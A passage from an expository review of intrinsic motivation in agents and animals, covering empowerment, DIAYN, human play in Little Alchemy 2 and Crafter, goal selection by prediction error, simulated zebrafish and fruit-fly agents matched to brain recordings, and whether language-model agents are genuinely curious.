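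Suppose a room has four doors that lead to four different places. If an agent picks a door at random, there are 2 bits of entropy about where it will end up. Knowing which door it picked removes all of that entropy, so the empowerment is 2 bits. In a second room, all four doors open onto the same corridor, so the agent's choice makes no difference and the empowerment is 0. The empowerment is also 0 if every door leads to one of four places at random, because choosing a different door does not change the odds.

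An agent that seeks empowerment therefore gains nothing from randomness. A screen that shows one of 50 images at random gives it 0 bits of empowerment. If a button brings up a new random image, the agent controls only whether the image changes, which gives it about 0.9 bits. Adding more images could never raise this above 1 bit. A separate button for each of the 50 images would give it 5.6 bits.

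Empowerment can also cover several steps. From a junction in the middle of the mouse maze, a mouse can make nine different sequences of two moves but can end up in only seven places, because three of the sequences return it to the starting junction. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the maximum as the number of steps times log₂ of the number of actions, which here would be 3.2 bits.

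The agent must also be able to perceive its influence. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat an agent with no perceivable influence as equivalent to a dead one, so a drive for empowerment is also a drive to stay alive. They see the measure as a proxy for being prepared. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They suggest that evolution produced animals that behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have no specific goal, though they do not consider this established.

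### Why control alone is not enough

An agent that seeks only empowerment may not explore at all. Salge and colleagues point out that the measure identifies good places to be once the agent knows how its surroundings work. A mouse at a junction with many options would have no reason to look for a dead end it had never seen.

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested this in a simulated grid with walls, lava that killed the agent and ice that made it slide unpredictably. Their first agent had a fixed list of states, each a position and a direction, and learned what its actions did by counting the results. Over 10,000 steps, the version rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. The version rewarded for information gain explored the most, but it kept trying to learn to predict the ice and often slid into the lava. Adding the two rewards worked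 better than using either alone. The agent with both rewards explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there, and discovered more states per death.

The second agent, based on DreamerV3, had to learn its own representation of the world from images. Empowerment again kept it in the first room. The combined reward still helped, but less clearly, partly because the other drives changed when the agent's states were not fixed. The world model kept changing how it represented familiar scenes, so an agent seeking novelty could find it without going anywhere. The measure of information gain also changed, and now compared the model's predictions with its inferences after each observation. Walls that moved at random kept these different, so an agent using this measure fixated on the moving walls, much as a surprise-seeking agent would.

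Mantiuk and colleagues then put the trained agents in new layouts where only the task gave reward. Agents trained with novelty or information gain did better in predictable worlds, while those trained with empowerment did better in random ones. Agents trained with the combinations generally did at least as well as those trained with the best single drive. The experiment used small grids and did not test whether people balance curiosity and control in this way.

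### Skills that an observer could tell apart

Another way to get a control-seeking agent moving is to reward it for whole patterns of behaviour rather than single actions. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a method called DIAYN that learns a set of *skills* without any reward from a task. At the start of each attempt, the program picks a skill number, z, at random and gives it to the agent, which behaves according to that number until the attempt ends. A second network, the discriminator, sees only the states the agent reaches and guesses which skill it is using. The agent's reward is

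r_int = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With eight equally likely skills, a state that reveals nothing earns 0, because q and p are both 1/8. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the correct skill, the reward is 1.97. If it gives the correct skill only 1%, the reward is −2.53.

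The agent and the discriminator help each other. As soon as one skill tends to end up slightly further left than another, the discriminator can use the difference, and the agent then earns more by exaggerating it. The full objective is

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z)

The first term keeps all the skills in use, which the program ensures by choosing each with equal probability. The second makes the skill easy to guess from the state. The third rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. Skills that act randomly have to keep to well-separated states, or the discriminator will confuse them.

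The discriminator identifies skills from states rather than actions because some actions have no visible effect. A robot arm could grip a cup with eight different forces, but if the cup stays still, these are not eight useful skills. Random images would not help the agent either, because they carry no information about which skill it is using.

In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway, so it learned to leave and spread out. An agent seeking one-step empowerment might never have found the room. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their method can be seen as maximising empowerment for an agent whose "actions" are skills.

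In simulated bodies, DIAYN produced running, hopping and backflips, and some of the skills solved standard tasks for which the agent had never received a reward. Starting from the most successful skill also sped up learning of the task itself. But distinguishable skills were not always useful. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run in both directions and to fall over, while a four-legged "ant" learned many curved paths and no straight one. With eight skills, the reward for being recognisable cannot exceed ln 8, or 2.08, so once the discriminator is nearly always right, only the preference for randomness drives further learning.

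### Four elements and 720 things to make

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for a drive for empowerment in people by analysing about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2 (*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*). Players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine them two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, and later combinations lead to life, humans and eventually 720 elements. Only about one combination in 75 works. The game has no points, yet 563 people made more than 1,000 attempts.

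The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make, instead of calculating a channel capacity. This number is 83 for "human" and one for "alien". Since players don't know these numbers, the model used neural networks and the meanings of words to estimate whether a combination would work and what it would produce. The researchers compared each combination a player chose with a random alternative. In a regression that included both drives, the weight was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty, a preference for elements the player had used less often.

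Much of that effect may arise because a combination that fails cannot be empowering, so players who only want their next attempt to work will also seem to seek empowerment. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the weight on empowerment fell to between 0.06 and 0.08. A separate analysis that controlled for the predicted chance of success put it at 0.12 or 0.13. The analyses calculated empowerment differently, so their weights are not strictly comparable, but both suggest that the drive for empowerment itself is real and small. With millions of moves, even a very small effect is statistically significant.

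Players also strongly preferred elements they had just used, partly because failed ingredients stayed on the screen, but this preference did not explain the effect of empowerment. Self-chosen goals might explain it. As Brändle and colleagues acknowledge, someone trying to make a solar cell would take a different route from someone trying to make chicken soup. Either player might make versatile elements along the way without caring how versatile they were.

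Players were more likely to continue after making versatile elements, and slightly more likely to stop after successfully making elements they couldn't use to make anything else. This pattern fits empowerment better than it fits a simple wish to succeed.

The researchers also ran two smaller versions of the game with paid participants. In one, 97 people saw the usual names and pictures. In the other, 98 people saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures, but the underlying combinations were the same. The weight on empowerment was 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second, while the weight on uncertainty was 0.09 in both. People evidently need some knowledge of the world to guess what will be useful. But they need the same knowledge to guess what will work, so this comparison does not show which of the two they were pursuing.

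### Adults, children and programs in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people and programs in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers told 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 how the controller worked, gave them no objective and let them play for up to 20 minutes. The adults averaged about 2,700 actions each and the children about 1,300.

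The programs came in four types, with 13 agents of each. One type was rewarded for visiting varied states, one for information gain, and one for achievements such as making a pickaxe. The fourth acted at random. The three types that learned had a million steps each. Even so, adults made more progress than either type of curious agent on every measure. Children did about as well as the agents seeking information gain and covered more of the map. People had the advantage of recognising trees and axes and knowing what to do with them. Many had also played Minecraft, although the researchers found that this made little difference.

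Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from what each player had done:

- *Entropy* measured how varied the player's states were, where a state included what the player was carrying and facing.
- *Information gain* rewarded actions the player had rarely tried in a given state, which makes it closer to novelty as defined here.
- *Empowerment* used the one-step formula above, with probabilities taken from the player's own experience, and added up the result over all states.

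All three measures were positively correlated with achievements among adults, but only entropy and empowerment were among children. Children tried as many different things as adults, but more of what they tried had no effect. Over time, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety might be a better guide early in exploration and control a better guide later.

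These correlations do not show that people pursue any of the three quantities. Someone who only wants a pickaxe has to gather wood, build a table and make the tool, and each step brings new states and new things to do. Likewise, the agents seeking information gain reached higher empowerment than the children without being rewarded for it. Their entropy and empowerment were no higher than those of the agents rewarded for achievements. No agent was trained to seek empowerment, because calculating it takes too much computation at this scale.

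The curves may also differ partly because of how the two measures are calculated. A player who has visited 100 states equally often has an entropy of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Visiting another 100 just as often raises this by only 15%, to 5.3. But the empowerment measure is a sum, so if each state offers the same amount of control, doubling the number of states doubles the total. The same pattern appeared in every group, including the programs, so it need not mean that players' motives changed. A better test would have players choose between a versatile tool and an equally difficult achievement that opens no further options.

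The results also changed between versions of the paper. The preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), reported that human progress correlated consistently only with entropy and empowerment. The final version adds information gain for adults, which weakens the case for preferring entropy and empowerment when designing agents. The preprint also reported that children who talked to themselves more had significantly higher empowerment. In the final version, no such link with the amount of talking is significant.

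What the children talked about may matter more. Among the ten who said enough to analyse, the share of remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", correlated with achievements at 0.80, while the share that were questions had no significant correlation. This is only a hint, because the sample is small and children who were already doing well may have had more goals to talk about.

### Choosing what to aim for

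An agent can set itself goals without using words. In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, the policy receives a goal along with the current state, and the agent earns a reward when it reaches that goal. An agent that chooses its own goals also needs a rule for choosing them.

One such rule is to pick goals at which the agent is improving, so that learning progress is measured by success instead of prediction. Suppose a mouse's success rate has stayed at 95% for reaching a familiar dead end, risen from 30% to 50% for finding the water port quickly, and stayed at zero for opening a sealed door. The mouse is improving only at finding the water port, so under this rule it practises that. Once it has mastered the route, its success rate stops rising and it switches to another goal. Measuring success also means that the agent doesn't have to predict every detail of a noisy image.

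*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a 2007 program that used a similar idea. It had several "experts", each learning its own policy, and a "selector" that chose which one acted. During a "childhood" phase, the selector's reward was the chosen expert's temporal-difference error, so the selector favoured experts that were getting better. More recent agents can choose goals without such a rule. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) reports that an AI agent left without a task invented games and built temples.

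Gershman wants a more general account of where goals come from. An ordinary objective, such as points in a game, is the same for every agent. A *subjective function* scores possible goals according to the agent's own current state, so two agents in the same place can reasonably want different things. Gershman's main proposal is to score a goal, g, by the total reward prediction error the agent can expect while pursuing it:

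U(g) = expected value of (δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + …) = V(g) − V̂(g)

V̂ is the value the agent currently expects from pursuing the goal, and V is the value it would really get. The sum is so simple because each step's estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Some illustrative values for the mouse show how the rule works:

| Goal | Value the mouse expects | Value it would get | Score |
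|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dead end | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| New dead end within reach | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Sealed door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old route, now partly blocked | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The mouse picks the new dead end. Once it has learned the way there, its expectation rises to match the real value, and the goal stops being attractive. An agent that maximised reward alone would keep choosing the easiest goal. The rule also reuses an error that the agent already computes, and the rule is hard to cheat. If the mouse could assign every place the same high value, it would soon expect that value and have no positive errors left.

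But the mouse doesn't know what is in the third column. If it did, it could correct its expectations without going anywhere. Gershman accepts that the agent must anticipate which goals will turn out better than expected. It might do this by remembering which kinds of goals have surprised it before, but that would be close to tracking progress.

The mouse avoids the blocked route just when it has something new to learn there. Chartouny and colleagues saw the same problem in signed learning progress. Gershman prefers to keep the sign because an agent attracted to every large error could spend much of its time disappointed.

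Gershman also uses the rule to explain why people sometimes avoid information. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing, as the rule predicts for someone whose expectations are too high. Pigeons will accept less food in exchange for early news about it, which Gershman explains by assuming that they underestimate its value. An account that can explain both seeking and avoiding information needs an independent measure of what the person or pigeon expected, or it would fit almost any result.

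Children's play is a more natural case of setting arbitrary goals. In an experiment that Gershman describes, researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. Children encouraged to make a game of it tended to jump for a higher one. Jumping has a less certain outcome and could teach them about their abilities, as the theory suggests, but they may also just enjoy jumping.

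Gershman has not yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm, and it is unclear how it would work with a very large number of possible goals. If dopamine neurons supply the prediction errors, altering their activity should change both which goals an animal chooses and how well it learns to reach them.

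## Curious simulated animals compared with recordings from real ones

In most of the tests so far, researchers started with the behaviour of a person or an animal and looked for the drive that best fitted it, but they can also start with the drive. They train an agent in a simulated animal body on an intrinsic reward, without showing it how the real animal moves, and then compare its behaviour and network activity with recordings from the animal. If only one drive produces a good match, that is some evidence that the animal has a similar drive.

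*Neurobehavior of exploring AI agents* tested Plan2Explore in a simulated labyrinth. This program, by Sekar and colleagues, heads for places where its networks' predictions differ. It behaved like an animal in some ways but explored far less efficiently than mice do.

Animals of the same species differ from one another, so no model can match all of them perfectly. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using those differences as the standard. A model passes if it differs from the animals no more than they differ from one another, in both behaviour and internal activity. The test includes internal activity because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Aran Nayebi, a co-author of the paper, also helped supervise the two main studies in this section.

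### A zebrafish that gives up swimming

Larval zebrafish tend to hold their position by swimming against a current. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues fixed the heads of larvae in place and moved stripes beneath them, so that it looked to the fish as if they were drifting backwards. Sometimes swimming changed the stripes' motion as it would in open water, and sometimes it had no effect. When it had no effect, the fish struggled for a while, gave up, and later tried again, a pattern called futility-induced passivity.

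Because young zebrafish are transparent, Mu and colleagues could record activity across the whole brain. Neurons that release noradrenaline signalled each failed attempt to swim. Astrocytes, brain cells that do not fire like neurons, slowly built up calcium in response. When the calcium reached a certain level, other neurons shut down swimming.

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, built a simulated fish with five motorised joints and gave it a drive called 3M-Progress, short for Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress. The agent has two world models. It learns the first while swimming freely, after which the researchers freeze it. It learns the second in the experiment, where swimming does nothing. The mismatch, ε, is the squared difference between their predictions, and the intrinsic reward is

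r_int = |running average of ε − ε|

Suppose that ε is 1 when the fish swims, because the first model predicts that the stripes will respond, and 0 when it rests. Suppose also that the running average moves a tenth of the way towards the current value at each step. If the fish has been resting for a long time, its first step of swimming earns a reward of 1. After ten steps of swimming, the average has risen to 0.65, so another step earns only 0.35, while resting would earn 0.65. If the fish then rests, the reward for resting shrinks in the same way. Because the first model never changes, the reward does not fade as the fish learns, so the fish has a lasting reason to alternate between swimming and resting.

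The researchers compared the 3M-Progress agent with others driven by the intrinsic curiosity module, random network distillation (RND), disagreement between networks, and learning progress. All the agents also received a small penalty for effort. Only the 3M-Progress agent kept switching between swimming and resting. The others eventually settled into doing only one of the two.

To compare the agent with the brain, Keller and colleagues used recordings of about 130,000 neurons and as many astrocytes. They averaged the activity around when a fish gave up, and matched each cell with the single unit in the agent's network that correlated with it best. By this measure, one real fish's activity predicted another's almost perfectly. The 3M-Progress agent captured nearly all the variation that a model could be expected to explain, much more than the other drives or an untrained network did. The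 researchers concluded that it had passed the NeuroAI Turing test on these data.

### How much the zebrafish match proves

Predicting the fish's brain activity was an easier test than the number of cells suggests. In a talk reported by Hadi (2026) in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Keller agreed that two patterns of activity account for nearly all the variation in the fish's brain during this behaviour. A network with many units is likely to contain some that rise or fall at about the right time. The agent with the intrinsic curiosity module predicted about 60% of the neural variation, even though it never behaved like a fish. Keller argues that models should therefore have to match behaviour as well. He also expects the better model to stay ahead in animals with more complicated brain activity, even if all the scores are lower.

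Feather and colleagues similarly note that a model may meet their own standard only because the data are too simple to expose its faults.

The other difficulty is that the researchers designed 3M-Progress with this fish in mind. The mismatch represents the noradrenaline neurons, and the running average represents the astrocytes. An agent that learns to predict its reward must track both, so its network was likely to contain units resembling the two kinds of cell. The match therefore shows that the description of the circuit can be turned into a reward that produces the right behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than if someone had proposed the drive for other reasons and then found it in the fish.

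The first world model also came from an agent with an extrinsic reward. The researchers rewarded this agent for swimming to a target and let it rest there, so that the model would cover both swimming and resting. They argue that this reward could not have taught the final agent its behaviour, because only the world model carried over and the new agent had to learn its own policy. This answers the worry that they trained the switching directly, and answers it well, but their choice of training data for the first model still affects where the mismatch is large.

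Whether the fish is exploring is also debatable. It normally swims to stay in place, so when swimming fails it may be saving energy and checking now and then whether anything has changed. A penalty for effort alone did not reproduce the pattern, but a drive to hold position combined with a rule for giving up might. Keller and colleagues tested a hand-built controller based on Mu's circuit, and it predicted the brain activity less well than their agent did. But the controller has few variables to match with the cells, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

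### Twenty drives in a simulated fly

The fruit-fly study avoids some of these problems by testing many existing drives. Its recordings come from *Neural correlates of future volitional action in Drosophila* (Brezovec, Berger and colleagues, 2023), in which flies with their heads fixed in place walked on a floating ball in the dark. In the inferior posterior slope, activity on the two sides of the brain began to differ more than ten seconds before a turn, and the difference predicted which way the fly would go. Because the flies had no external cues about where to turn, the researchers interpreted the signal as long-term planning.

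Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, asked whether an agent with an intrinsic drive would develop a similar signal. The agent controlled a detailed simulated fly by choosing one of seven ready-made actions every tenth of a second: walk forward, turn left or right, turn hard left or right, stop, or groom. The researchers trained one agent on each of 20 drives, each for 50 million decisions, with the same body, network and surroundings. The surroundings contained obstacles and smells, and each training episode lasted five seconds.

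They then stopped training the agents and put them on a simulated ball without light or smells for nine 30-minute runs, to match the nine real flies. They used a simple classifier, or decoder, to predict the direction of each turn from activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. The scores average the accuracy on left turns and on right turns, so guessing gives 50%. A second decoder used only the average forward and turning speeds in the same period, to test how well walking alone predicted the direction of the turn.

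| | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from walking speeds | Left turns | Right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1,362 | 2,424 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 894 | 785 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 76 | 121 |
| Learning progress | 60.3% | 72.4% | 10,320 | 295 |
| Model-based Active Exploration | 50.0% | 92.2% | 4 | 18,486 |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 53.9% | 52.3% | 195 | 189 |

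DIAYN, which rewards an agent for skills that an observer could tell apart, matched the flies best overall. Never Give Up, which combines RND with a novelty bonus that resets in each episode, came close to the flies on internal activity, but its agent turned less than once a minute. The 92.2% figure for Model-based Active Exploration, which rewards disagreement among 32 world models, depends on only four left turns.

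The researchers could not score nine of the 20 drives, because three of those agents never turned and six turned in only one direction. The agent driven by the intrinsic curiosity module made about 15,000 right turns and no left ones. These agents did not behave like flies, but their drives may not be the only cause. An agent that the researchers had trained to find smells also turned only to the right on the ball, so the dark, unfamiliar test may have caused odd behaviour in agents that coped well elsewhere. The researchers also simplified several of the methods and trained each agent only once, so another run might change the ranking.

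Kutscher and colleagues gave more weight to the ratio of the two accuracies than to either alone. Internal activity predicted the flies' turns 1.10 times as well as it predicted their walking speeds, and the ratio for DIAYN was also 1.10. They also looked for a pattern that Brezovec and colleagues had found in the flies, where the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain varied with turning and the sum varied with forward speed. The agent has no left and right hemispheres, so they searched its network for two patterns of activity whose difference and sum varied with turning and speed in the same way.

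| | Correlation of difference with turning | Correlation of sum with forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| DIAYN | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The search picked the best of 45 possible pairs, which would inflate the resemblance for any network. But the untrained network went through the same search and did much worse, so training must have produced most of the resemblance.

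### Plans and fixed habits

The DIAYN agent's turns were more predictable than the flies', so its higher score is a mismatch. Part of the gap may come from noise in the flies' brain imaging, since the researchers could read the agent's activity exactly. Imaging noise does not explain why walking speeds also predicted the agent's turns better, by 14 points. The agent also turned less often, about six times a minute compared with about 14 for the flies.

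Much of the predictability probably comes from how DIAYN works. Each run used a single skill throughout, and the network always received that skill's number as an input. If a skill favours left turns, a decoder that can recognise the skill can predict left turns however far ahead they are. The agent had little chance to learn to plan a turn eight seconds ahead, because its training episodes lasted only five seconds.

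The agent's memory also added little to the information in its body state. A decoder given only the body-state input, such as joint angles and speeds, reached 79.1%, more than half of the way from the 74.7% for walking speeds to the 82.1% for the network. Kutscher and colleagues have no comparably detailed record of the flies' legs, so nobody knows how much of the flies' neural signal posture would account for.

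The flies' score may also depend partly on individual turning habits. The researchers pooled turns from all nine flies, one of which turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. A decoder that recognised each fly and always guessed its more common direction would score about 61%, not far below the 66.5% from the neurons. It is unclear whether the actual decoder could tell the flies apart, but predicting each fly's turns separately would remove the problem.

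Kutscher and colleagues accept that the agent's signal probably reflects a lasting strategy, but see this as a strength of the model. Individual flies are known to prefer one direction, much as people are left- or right-handed. They suggest that a fly's small brain may favour one fixed way of exploring, while evolution keeps a variety of strategies in the population so that flies together cover more ground. On this view, each of DIAYN's skills corresponds to a fly. They point out that keeping a skill fixed is not enough to explain the result, because an untrained DIAYN network and another skill-learning method, which also kept one skill per run, did not produce the same variety.

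It may still be necessary. The other four skill-learning methods changed skills every five or ten seconds, so most or all of their information about the current skill was out of date by the time of the turn. Testing DIAYN with a new skill every five seconds would show how much of its advantage depends on this difference.

The match in variety also depends heavily on two flies. The researchers measured each fly's preference as the logarithm of the ratio of its right turns to its left turns. The standard deviation was 1.90 among the flies, 2.27 among DIAYN's runs and 0.34 for the untrained network. Without the two most lopsided flies, the flies' standard deviation falls to about 0.42, much closer to the untrained network's than to DIAYN's. Brezovec and colleagues attributed some of the flies' preferences to slight differences in how they had mounted the flies on the ball, so the extreme flies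 may not represent natural variety.

The researchers tried seven combinations of layers in each agent's network and reported the best. This can inflate a score, but the choice made little difference for DIAYN, which scored between 81.3% and 82.1% with all seven.

The ready-made actions are a bigger limitation. The researchers justify them by noting that animals build their behaviour from recurring movements, but acknowledge that they restrict the agent mostly to walking on a flat surface. The study also tests only how a drive affects the choice of turns, not whether it would lead an animal to invent them. Even the untrained network turned left and right about equally often.

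### From a match to a mechanism

The two studies favour different drives but do not contradict each other, because the fish study did not test DIAYN and the fly study did not test 3M-Progress. Fish and flies may also have different drives, or the same animal may use different ones in different situations. DIAYN and 3M-Progress have each matched only one behaviour in one species so far, so neither is yet a good candidate for a general theory of animal curiosity.

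In Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI*, Nayebi argues that such models should converge on what brains do. He says that hard problems have few solutions, so an agent that solves one will probably resemble a brain that has solved it too. This may well be true of recognising objects or finding food in a changing world. But switching between swimming and resting, or turning left and right on a ball, is simple enough that many different mechanisms could produce it.

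The fish study provides some evidence that the agent and the brain share a signal, since both keep track of failed attempts to move. The fly study shows a looser resemblance, in that both systems contain information about later turns. Neither study establishes that the agent and the animal use the same mechanism.

A stricter version of the NeuroAI Turing test would help. Feather and colleagues suggest that if a model is meant to explain differences between animals, separately trained copies of it should vary as much as the animals do. For the fly study, this would mean training DIAYN many times and checking the results against flies whose data weren't used to choose the decoder's settings.

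Interventions would be more decisive, as they were for the rival accounts of dopamine. Much of the groundwork has been done in the fish. Mu and colleagues showed that fish don't reliably give up without their astrocytes. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* has since studied how noradrenaline acts through these cells, and *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* found that stimulating the noradrenaline neurons for a minute changed how fish swam. Keller and colleagues could decide in advance which units in their agent correspond to each type of cell, then switch those units off or drive them harder. If the agent shares the fish's mechanism, the same intervention should lengthen or shorten attempts to swim by a similar proportion in both.

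*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* describes a model of how a fly turns towards a goal. The researchers tested it by recording and manipulating the neurons that should steer the fly according to the model. These neurons influence turns about a tenth of a second later. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues studied other neurons that carry steering commands out of the brain. To test the slower signal, researchers would have to stimulate one side of the inferior posterior slope and count the fly's turns 8 to 15 seconds later. They could also push the agent's activity in the direction that predicts left turns and count its turns after the same delay. If the turns did not change, the activity would probably be a by-product of the habit, not its cause.

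Gebehart, Cruz and Chiappe report in *Angular Self-Motion Estimation for Action Selection in Walking Drosophila* that flies walking in the dark choose which way to turn according to how they drifted during the preceding forward run. In a simpler experiment, researchers could nudge the ball to create such a drift for both the real fly and the simulated one. A fly that follows this rule should change the direction of its next turn, whereas an agent with a strong fixed preference might keep turning in its usual direction.

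## Whether language-model agents are curious

The simulated fish and fly explored because their designers gave them an intrinsic reward. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results. It usually receives no such reward while it works, but it still explores. For instance, a coding agent opens files it has not read and tries fixes that may fail.

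### Where the exploration comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The softmax temperature controls how much the picks vary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this sampling as the main source of exploration when developers train models by reinforcement learning. Because this random exploration acts on words, ten attempts at a problem may be phrased differently but follow the same plan.

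Developers build more exploration around the model. The simplest way is to run several attempts. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, though less often if the attempts resemble one another. A tree search branches partway through an attempt, scores the partial solutions and extends the promising ones. Tools let the agent run a command and see what happens. Notes let it keep results after they have dropped out of the *context*, the text the model can read at once.

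Reinforcement learning after pretraining affects how the model uses all this. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one question, a program checks them, and each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. Training then makes the correct answer's tokens more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, just as the mouse learned nothing before its first drop of water. Task reward alone may also teach a language model to explore, as it taught the largest recurrent networks that Flimm and colleagues trained.

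### Five conditions

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore by random sampling rather than out of curiosity. The co-authors include Schmidhuber, whose 1991 program received a reward when its predictions improved. They point out that the model's weights stay fixed while the agent works. Temperature, repeated attempts, search and retrieved documents change how the program samples or what is in the model's context, but not the function that turns a context into next-token probabilities.

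From the older work on artificial curiosity, they derive four conditions for a curious agent and a fifth for an open-ended one:

1. *Predict the environment.* The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, as opposed to what it will itself write.
2. *Update from interaction.* Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. *Act in order to learn.* It favours actions that it expects to improve its predictions.
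4. *Retain the gain.* The improvement outlasts the context in which the agent made it.
5. *Choose what to investigate.* The agent sets its own questions.

Their example is a pair of agents studying a new material. For a numerical version, suppose that one of 16 additives makes the material crack, and that an agent can mix a batch with any selection of them and see whether it cracks. The first agent generates varied guesses and tests them one at a time in no particular order. If it never repeats a test, it needs 8.4 batches on average to identify the additive. The second agent predicts whether each possible batch would crack under each hypothesis. A batch with one additive has an expected information gain of 0.23 nats, and a batch with eight has 0.69. The second agent therefore tests eight additives, then four, then two, then one, and always identifies the right one in four batches.

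| Condition | Sampling agent | Curious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Guesses causes without predicting results | Predicts each batch under each hypothesis |
| Update from interaction | Adds failed tests to its context | Rules out hypotheses |
| Act in order to learn | Tests in arbitrary order | Runs the most informative test |
| Retain the gain | Loses results that leave its context | Stores the surviving hypotheses |
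| Choose what to investigate | Studies the material it was assigned | Studies the material it was assigned |

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a behavioural test for each of the first four conditions. To test prediction, researchers have the agent state the result it expects before it acts, then score its answer. To test updating, they compare the agent with a copy that did not see the same observations, and the agent's errors on new cases should fall more than the copy's. To test retention, they clear the context but keep the agent's notes, which should leave its accuracy intact. If they wipe both, the accuracy should disappear.

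The test for whether an agent acts in order to learn has two parts. When two actions are about equally useful for the task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, much as the monkeys preferred early news about their drink. This preference should disappear when researchers remove the agent's intrinsic signal. The second part can't be applied to a model that learned to explore from task reward alone, because it has no intrinsic signal to remove.

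A few existing systems come close to being curious. WorldLLM keeps hypotheses about its surroundings in plain language, revises them after each observation, and uses its prediction errors to choose actions. Amayuelas and colleagues count it as meeting the first four conditions, even though its weights never change. They rate Voyager and AlphaEvolve lower. Voyager builds a library of skills but never scores a prediction, and AlphaEvolve improves programs towards a goal set by people.

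### Learning with fixed weights

The main reply is that a network with fixed weights can still learn through changes in its activity, as the model of the prefrontal cortex did and as language models do from examples in a prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this *in-context learning* can meet the conditions on prediction and updating. They argue that it does not meet the other two conditions by itself, because the task drives the agent's choices and the agent loses what it has learned when the context is gone.

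That concession removes most of the argument from fixed weights. Any deterministic learning rule, together with its starting values, is a fixed function from a history to the next choice probabilities. Two mice that use the same temporal-difference update, with the same starting values and history, end up with the same Q-values, but they have still learned. The remaining question, whether expected learning influences what an agent does next, is empirical.

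The retention condition looks more like a choice of definition. A person with severe amnesia could spend an afternoon absorbed in working out how a puzzle box opens and forget it by evening, and most people would still call that curiosity. The condition on acting to learn is also narrower than it seems, because it includes prediction error, information gain and learning progress but not novelty. In the experiment with 50 random pictures, novelty explained people's choices best, so a strict reading of the condition might exclude many of the participants.

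Amayuelas and colleagues openly want to reserve the word "curiosity", and they ask only that anyone who uses it state which conditions a system meets, which would be an improvement. But their headline claim is stronger than their own rules allow. They say that where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. The computation by which a language model chooses its next action may be hidden in this way, and it might well depend on what the model would learn.

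Someone could also build the missing part. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) trained a separate policy to collect observations that improve a frozen model's predictions. One of their rewards measures how much better the model predicts everything that comes later when it has seen a given observation than when it hasn't. If seeing the observation raises the model's probability for a later event from 40% to 80%, that event adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the reward.

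They proved that, outside special cases, no reward calculated from a limited number of the model's predictions will always match the true expected information gain. Surprise overestimates that gain by the amount of irreducible randomness, which is the noisy-TV problem. The with-and-without reward has a subtler bias. Suppose an agent knows a building's plan perfectly, but each door leads to one of several rooms at random. Seeing which room it has reached helps it predict the next one, so it earns a reward without learning anything about the building.

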